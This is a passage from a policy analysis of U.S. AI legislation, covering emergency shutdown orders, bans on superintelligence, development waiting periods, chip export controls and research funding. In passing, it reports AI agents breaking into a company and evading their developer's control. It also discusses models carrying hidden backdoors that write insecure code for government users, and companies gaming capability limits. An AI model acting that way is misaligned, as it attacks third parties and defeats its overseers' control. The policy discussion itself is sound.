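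Neither obstacle applies to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency orders can cover development and internal use. The attack also matches two of the bill's routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Secretary would still have to find a risk of harm on the bill's catastrophic scale. The break-in did far less harm than that, so the case would rest on what the same agents might do next time. That case seems reasonable, given that a thousand agents had just attacked another company. But OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week, so an order could only have prevented a second one.

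Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably have lost. The incident involved a cyberattack and a model escaping control, both of which the draft lists, but once OpenAI had stopped the exercise, a judge would have had little reason to think a billion-dollar disaster was imminent.

Tests should be excluded from the events that can trigger a shutdown because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in sealed environments so that they can correct it. They would look less hard for that behavior if finding it could lead to a shutdown. The exclusion should therefore cover only what happens inside the sealed environment, such as an agent lying to a simulated supervisor, and not an agent breaking into a real company.

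Leaving out unreleased models is harder to justify. A developer has its most capable model before anyone else can use it, and may run thousands of copies with access to the company's code. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Axios that insiders could misuse such models or that the models could leak to adversaries. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of waiting for a release.

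### False alarms and missed disasters

Stopping a widely used model is expensive. Bigco's revenue of $70 billion over three years averages about $64 million a day, so a 45-day shutdown would cost it nearly $3 billion in sales. If its customers lost the same amount, the total would be about $6 billion.

Suppose officials fear a disaster that would do $100 billion in damage. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it removed at least a 6 percent chance of that disaster. But at 6 percent, 94 out of 100 such shutdowns would prevent nothing. Officials who used the power correctly would look wrong nearly every time, and the company and its customers would say so. That is a reason to expect officials to use the power too rarely, though the June order shows that an administration hostile to a company might not hesitate.

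Smaller orders can be justified by smaller risks. Suspending one feature, such as the ability to run code on other people's systems, might cost $60 million and would be worthwhile if it removed a chance of only about 1 in 1,700. Both House bills allow partial restrictions, which in practice may matter more than the power to shut a model down completely.

The maximum fines are also small for a company of Bigco's size. The fine for ignoring a FRONTIER Act order would be at most $10 million a day, less than a sixth of Bigco's daily sales. The threat of prison for executives who willfully defied the order would probably have more effect.

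### Models beyond American reach

An emergency order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because nobody can recall published weights. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the model. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so it would not apply to a company that only published weights.

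Foreign developers are even harder for Congress to reach. The Office of Rep. Lieu has noted the debate over whether to restrict Chinese models with public weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as they catch up with American models. Congress can bar American companies from offering such models, but it cannot stop Moonshot from training new ones.

This objection is modest for an emergency order, because stopping one dangerous American model for 45 days is useful even if a weaker Chinese model remains available. It is much more serious for a long pause on all advanced training. If Chinese developers were six months behind, a three-month pause might halve the American lead and a year-long one might reverse it. Supporters of a pause can reply that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down too. How much they would slow is uncertain and depends partly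 on their access to chips.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Emergency orders work only if officials can recognize a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can do this reliably, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They warn that judging models case by case could let companies continue dangerously with official approval.

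A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would pause AI development above a compute threshold and permanently ban superintelligence, with neither limit depending on case-by-case judgment. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would also direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

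The pause would end once a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. Setting one up could take years. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later but had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013.

Companies normally gain from delays in regulation, because they can carry on as before until the rules are ready. Because this bill ties the pause to the regulator, they would instead want the agency to finish quickly, and might accept stricter rules to get them sooner. But opponents of AI would then gain from delay, and could prolong the pause by challenging the rules in court.

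The ban raises the different problem of defining what it forbids. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

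The first definition covers much more than most people mean by superintelligence, because a system only has to match humans. Existing models may already qualify. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain." A developer could argue that its model still fails at some things most people find easy. The definition does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many domains are enough. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a company facing a permanent ban would certainly argue that this one is.

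The second definition describes the real fear, but regulators would find it almost impossible to apply in time, because no safe experiment could show that a system was able to overthrow the government. They would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking and deception, and experts would disagree about the inference.

### A waiting period before a model builds the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are large. He still wants companies to slow down. According to CNA, he warned in September that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, and perhaps within six months.

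Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation that Anthropic's CEO proposed. Under them, authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or did not meet the safety standards for its level of ability. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

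The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which could speed up with each new model. The delay would be shorter than the waiting period itself, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the old model's pace, and the new model makes research either 2 or 10 times as fast:

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
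|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 60-day wait adds only 30 days at the slower speed but makes the work take four times as long at the faster one. A waiting period therefore slows work only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more if progress starts to run away, which is sensible for a speed limit. The first row may be close to today's speed. METR has found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

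The table also supports the critics. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams. Even with a 60-day wait, the faster model would cut the work from 180 days to 72.

Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, imagines a takeoff that needs just six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 90 days would total about a year and a half. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but regard other parts of the argument for slowing down as less clear.

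A law would have to close some loopholes. If the wait applied only to a large jump in ability, a company could take several small steps instead. If the wait began when training ended, a company that updated its model continuously might argue that training had never ended. Anthropic lets researchers use a new model for safety and security work during its 14-day wait if the company has judged the model safe for internal use. This exception is reasonable, but a tool that finds errors in safety code also finds them in training code. Enforcing the wait would require someone inside the company who could read the logs, and another of Amodei's principles would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

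Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He noted that the company had supported only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did none of these things. Amodei says he will make passing as much of the plan as possible one of his top priorities. The essay's plan would let authorities stop a model for failing a safety standard, while the draft would require an imminent catastrophe and a judge's approval.

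### Limits on how capable a model can be

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

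Their proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Companies already track something similar during training, and it is a single number that a law could use. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This seems right, because practice can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit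 while its model became far more dangerous. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a measure.

The OpenAI proposal is for industry standards, not a statute. It might still need help from Congress, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

Congress might avoid having to define "too powerful to control" by combining the two companies' ideas. It could use a measurable threshold, based on computing, test results or both, only to decide which developers must prove that they can monitor and shut down their models. The threshold could be rough, since crossing it would not ban anything. The proof would then be the difficult part, because there is no agreed test for whether people can control a model. A regulator that demanded strong evidence would in effect impose a pause, and one that accepted weak evidence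 would give the stamp of approval that Westover and Sheffield fear. Congress would therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

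## Keeping chips and models from rival states

A U.S. emergency order can stop an American model but cannot stop a company in Beijing from training one. Congress can still influence how much computing power that company has. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips are American designs, and the machines that make them come mostly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Congressional Research Service left chips and export controls out of its AI options, but any security strategy should include them because they take effect before a rival's model exists.

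### How a chip gets a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which data center chips need an export license. It mainly uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does per second with how precise they are. The H200 from Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, scores 15,832, and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

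The company that wants to ship the chips applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If the agencies disagree, the dispute goes to committees of more senior officials and can end with the president. Congress has no part in the decision. Licensing records are confidential, though congressional committees can request them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse licenses to export chips like the H200 to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s. In return, the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced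 Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review.

By May 11, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The public learned the total only in November, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records. For comparison, a Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

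None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 sales to China. But a university in China that is on the US export blacklist and has close ties to the Chinese military bought some H200s in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

According to the same article, an Nvidia lawyer told House investigators that BIS shared a draft of the sale conditions with the company, which then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and presented their views on a call with US agencies. It is unclear whether BIS adopted any of the edits. Regulators often consult sellers, but here the buyers that the conditions were meant to restrain also gave input. The 25 percent fee is another problem because it gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses. If the 880,000 chips sold for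 $25,000 each, the government would collect $5.5 billion.

### The route through the defense bill

Congress tried to change the rules in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final defense bill did not include it, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland.

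A scandal at Nvidia revived the effort. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was under investigation for possible smuggling. China denies the allegation, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he never believed she was a spy. Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on November 12, and returned 11 days later after President Trump pressed the board. Leaders of both parties then backed chip restrictions in the annual defense bill.

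Negotiators chose the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales, the Chip Security Act on chip tracking, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose approval they still needed, Eastland reports. As of December 4 the final text was not public, though people familiar with the talks said the bills had changed little. The latest full drafts of the first two bills are amendments that House Republicans offered in June.

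The defense bill could still run into trouble. Twelve senators want to remove its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. A veto over the chip measures looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump needs the bill for defense spending and the Iran war. The White House has also signaled support for some of the measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

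### Limits on sales and a review by Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away much of the discretion that made the H200 approvals possible. Mast's June draft, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies whose parents are based there. Here is how it would treat three chips:

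| Chip | TPP score | Current policy for China | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review | No licenses at first, then possible after Congress reviews them |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | Always denied |
| An invented chip first sold in 2027 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review | Always denied |

The invented chip is much weaker than the H200, but the draft would ban it because it is new. The draft would ban any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that scores 4,800 or more. This would close a loophole that Nvidia used after the first controls in 2022, when it designed a chip for China, the H800, that fell just inside the limits. Commerce had to write another rule a year later to stop its sale.

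The draft would cancel all existing licenses for older chips like the H200 and require BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The draft sets no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Secretary would control how long the freeze lasted.

After the freeze, BIS would have to send each proposed license to two committees 30 days before approving it, including the buyer, quantity and conditions. Congress could block the license by passing a joint resolution in that time. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

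The comparison with arms sales is not very encouraging, because Congress has never blocked one by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and presidents rarely sign resolutions blocking sales that their own administrations have approved. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

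The June draft is even weaker than the arms sales process. The version Mast introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), included a fast track that would have kept a minority of senators from preventing a vote. The June draft left it out, so 41 senators could block a vote until the license could take effect. If BIS sent Congress a license on March 1, 2027, Congress would have to send the president a resolution by about March 18. Otherwise, because he has ten days to veto it, Congress might not get it back before the license could take effect. Any override would also have to happen before then.

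The certifications BIS must make may matter more than the vote. BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly, which an honest official could hardly do for Tencent. Another certification, on the supply of chips for American buyers, preserves part of the GAIN AI Act. But the licensing provisions give only Congress the power to reject a certification that an official signs dishonestly.

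The bill would also let American companies ship chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license if they meet security standards, know who their customers are and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. This would help American cloud companies compete abroad while keeping the chips under their control.

Reports on the final version differ on how long the ban lasts. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. Both could be true if the ban has no end date but BIS can change the technical limits after a set period, as the June draft allows after 24 months.

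### Smuggling and chips that report their location

Licensing cannot stop smugglers, who don't apply for licenses. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the operation had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

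Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the June draft of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. Companies could use on-site audits, regular statements from a trustworthy American operator, or signal-based location checks.

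In the signal check, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers round trip, so the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer. The check can show that a chip sold to a Singapore data center is not in China, though it can't give an exact address.

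Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. The feasibility argument became hard to defend on November 30, when Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud customers to install Nvidia software that can track where chips are.

The draft still has large limits. It bars Commerce from requiring a kill switch or changes to the hardware, so a location check could reveal a smuggled chip but not disable it. The requirement applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would probably miss chips already installed abroad. Commerce could also waive it if tracking hurt American competitiveness and other conditions were met. A chip that stays in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a company in Beijing were using it over the internet.

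### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but for years they seemed free to rent them in other countries. Export law covers shipments of goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service did not count as such a shipment. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and some rented them to Chinese customers.

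The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) score above 12 million, or about 758 H100 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers that already do this have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts computing used only for product and content recommendations, such as those of online stores.

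The threshold is low compared with what training a frontier model requires. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, 758 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could not get around this by renting 700 chips from each of 20 data centers and training one model on all of them, because the rule counts the chips in linked data centers together. But the company could much more easily split the work of running a finished model among unconnected data centers, so the rule is probably better at limiting training than use.

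To enforce the rule, BIS relies on chip sellers to check their customers' customers. If a data center refuses to disclose who rents its chips, the seller has to assume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. That suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. BIS now says a 2023 rule already covered some rentals, and it has asked companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting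 GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals contestable.

Export law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so a data center might have to wait until BIS penalized it to challenge the rule. Congress could settle whether the rule is legal. Eastland reports that the latest AI OVERWATCH Act includes limits on remote access, which would give at least part of the rule a clearer legal basis. Congress could also extend the limits to chips inside the United States. The November rule does not cover those chips, so a Chinese company that loses its data center in Malaysia could try to rent one in Virginia.

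### The machines that make chips

Limits on buying, smuggling and renting chips give Chinese companies a reason to make their own. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The main suppliers include ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The US government would first negotiate with allies. If that failed, it would impose its own controls on foreign companies.

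Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance by their manufacturers, so controls on service can affect machines that China already owns. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China. Under the version that negotiators approved, companies can apply for permission, according to Eastland. The change softens the bill but gives Washington something to trade, since it could grant permission to companies whose governments cooperated.

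ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and European leaders have urged the United States to drop the measure. Allies that refused to cooperate could share less information about diversion, and their companies would have a reason to design American parts out of their machines. China has objected to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

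### Do the controls slow China down?

There is fairly good evidence that export controls limit China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. The head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's main problem was chip bans, not money. Some Chinese companies have also rented chips in Malaysia or paid smugglers for them, which they would have little reason to do if they could get enough at home. But Americans have also invested far more in data centers, so the controls do not explain the whole gap.

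The effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to fit the first controls. This shows that loopholes mattered and that good engineers can do a lot with limited hardware. A country with less computing power can also copy methods others have discovered, which takes fewer resources than finding them. The chip shortage probably hurts more when a company wants to run many experiments or serve millions of users.

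Nvidia's main argument, as Huang makes it, is that keeping the company out of China will in the long run give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set global standards. Supporters of sales to China add that chips are smuggled in despite the controls, and that revenue from legal exports pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.

The argument about revenue seems weak for now. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China came to $2.4 billion in the three months ending in October, at most a few percent of its total revenue, and it has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. The argument about Huawei is stronger, but it assumes that Chinese companies would depend on Nvidia if they could. In 2025 Chinese regulators were already telling companies to avoid some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, and Beijing would probably support Huawei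 whatever Congress did. The June draft would require a strategy that assesses whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Congress would do better to know the answer before making the ban permanent.

Critics of Nvidia reply that the lead is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect. They also question the company's credibility because, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, Huang acknowledged under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

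Whether export controls are worthwhile depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Controls increase the American lead now but may produce a stronger Chinese competitor later. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, the lead is worth more than the lost market, but if progress takes decades, Huawei has time to catch up. The MATCH Act would make controls more likely to succeed in both cases, because a protected market does Huawei little good if it can't make enough chips to supply it. Success therefore depends most on allied cooperation, but ASML would lose a far larger share of its revenue than Nvidia would.

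Export controls also depend on enforcement. Both parties say BIS has too few experts, according to The Business Times. The Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed also suggests that staff and laws are not enough if senior officials are reluctant to act. Commerce agents spent months investigating the company before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, after the scandal. A Commerce spokesman told The New York Times that the department had followed proper procedure.

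### Stolen and copied models

A spy who steals a trained model needs far fewer chips than a company that trains one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than nine days, which would give security staff a much better chance of noticing.

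In a 2024 report, the research organization RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and described five levels of security. Companies at the time could not reach the highest level, which was meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND thought they would need help from the national security agencies to do so.

No federal statute sets a minimum level of security for every frontier developer. The November rule formally removed the Biden-era export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though a license requirement would not have prevented theft. The FRONTIER Act would let a company choose its level of protection, subject to the Commerce Department's minimum requirements.

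Congress could require developers to raise their security level as their models become more capable, and have the NSA or another agency test it by trying to break in. This would cost developers money, and restricting access would slow their researchers. The requirement would be easier to justify than many others because a theft would also harm people outside the company. If China copied a model that was good at hacking, the victims would include hospitals and power companies that had no contract with the developer.

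Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own models on those answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this. Developers would need to check who their customers are, much as the November rule expects data centers to do. Chip controls help a little, because a company with fewer chips can do less with what it has copied.

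### Chinese models in American government

The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, deals with the opposite problem, American agencies using Chinese AI. It would ban Chinese models with public weights from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Josh Gottheimer introduced it on October 1 with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican.

The risk of using a Chinese model depends on how an agency runs it. A chatbot app run by a Chinese company sends users' questions to that company. A model with public weights can run on the agency's own computers without sending anything to China. It could still have hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code when it detects a government user, and testers can't reliably find behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. That is a good reason to keep such models away from sensitive work.

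The ban on buying software would be harder to apply. American companies often start with a public Chinese model and train it further, and a vendor several steps removed may not know where its model came from. If the ban covered every model derived from Chinese weights, agencies would need a record of each model's origins, which few vendors now provide. Congress could begin with classified and critical systems and give vendors time to document the models used in other systems.

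## Paying for research, computing and power

Besides using export controls to hold rivals back, Congress can try to speed up American AI by paying for research and computers and by making it easier to build the power plants and transmission lines that data centers need. Both parties usually support research funding in principle, but Congress promises far more than it provides.

### Promised money and actual money

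Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorization sets up the program and may specify how much Congress can spend on it. An appropriation then provides the money, usually for one year. Different committees write the two kinds of law, and members can vote for a generous authorization without taking money from anything else.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, shows how far the two can diverge. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large increases in its budget through fiscal 2027:

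| NSF budget | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized in 2022 | $17.8 billion | $18.9 billion |
| President's request | $3.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| House committee's bill | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Appropriated | $8.75 billion | Not yet decided |

For 2026, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) about half of what it had authorized and more than twice what the president requested. Laws in 2002, 2007 and 2010 also authorized increases that Congress never fully funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). After inflation, the agency received only $195 million more in 2025 than in 2003.

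Money that Congress appropriates doesn't always reach the agency it was meant for. In 2025, Congress appropriated $234 million to the NSF for research facilities and labeled it emergency spending, but President Trump disagreed with the label and canceled the money.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 without final spending bills, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the University of Washington. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the House committee's bill would cut the NSF by 20 percent.

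### Grants for AI research

The president's request would protect AI funding while cutting most other science. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for AI, slightly more than in 2024. AI's share of the agency's regular budget would rise from 7 percent to about 17 percent.

Protecting AI grants may help less than it seems. The similar budget request for 2026 would have cut the NSF's computer science directorate by 65 percent and its mathematics and physical sciences directorate by 67 percent. AI companies recruit from those fields and use their results, so a country could keep its AI grants and still train fewer people who can do AI research.

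Some of the AI money goes to the research institutes that Congress endorsed in its 2020 AI law. An institute typically gets about $20 million over five years and links several universities. One led by the University of Oklahoma works on weather forecasting, and one at the University of Texas at Austin works on the mathematics of machine learning.

Federal agencies together spent $2.24 billion on research mainly about AI in 2024 and an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The president proposed $1.83 billion for 2026, or $2.8 billion including AI work within other programs.

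In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. Agencies other than the Pentagon were estimated to spend about $1.6 billion on AI in 2025. The senators' figure covers a broader range of spending, but that alone does not explain a twentyfold gap.

### Computing time for universities and small firms

A researcher with a grant may still be unable to afford enough computing. The National AI Research Resource pilot offers computing time, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. The agency is now setting up an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to make the service permanent.

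The pilot's $30 million for fiscal 2026 is small for this purpose. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years, more than $400 million a year. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, $30 million buys 15 million hours. Training one frontier model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours, so the year's money would pay for about a fifth of it. Split among 800 projects, the money would give each about two chips for a year. Donated computing adds to this, but the pilot is still mainly useful for studying or adapting existing models.

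The CREATE AI Act would put the program into law. Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, are among the sponsors of the Senate version, S. 4441, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The latest House text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), has three features that matter for its effect:

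- The NSF's director would set up the permanent program only after deciding that the pilot had been successful, and the text gives no test for success.
- Universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal money could use it. A startup with only private investors could not, unless the NSF and the White House science office added it to the list.
- Users would get a free tier and could pay for more, but the text names no sum for the program.

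Without a specified funding amount, the bill would make the program permanent in law but leave its size to the annual appropriations process. The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The evidence on who benefits is thin. The count of 800 projects doesn't show how many would have gone ahead anyway, or whether the computing time went to rich universities or to colleges with few computers of their own. The House text would require public yearly reports on the program's performance, and Congress could ask that they include those figures and the number of applicants turned away.

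### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs many of the government's largest supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump launched its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science by combining those machines with AI models and the national laboratories' data. The department announced $320 million in investments that December and later opened a competition worth more than $293 million for research teams, FedScoop reports.

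For fiscal 2027 the administration wants $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The money would come from funds Congress had already given to hydrogen projects, AIP reports. The House committee's bill would not make the transfer, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept. of Energy Funding Bill*.

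The rest of the request resembles the one for the NSF. It makes Genesis a main focus of the department's Office of Science but cuts the office's budget from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The House bill would raise it to $8.53 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The House has the better argument, because a model can suggest thousands of new battery materials, but someone still has to make and test them, and the Office of Science pays for many of the laboratories that do this work.

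### Computers for the Pentagon

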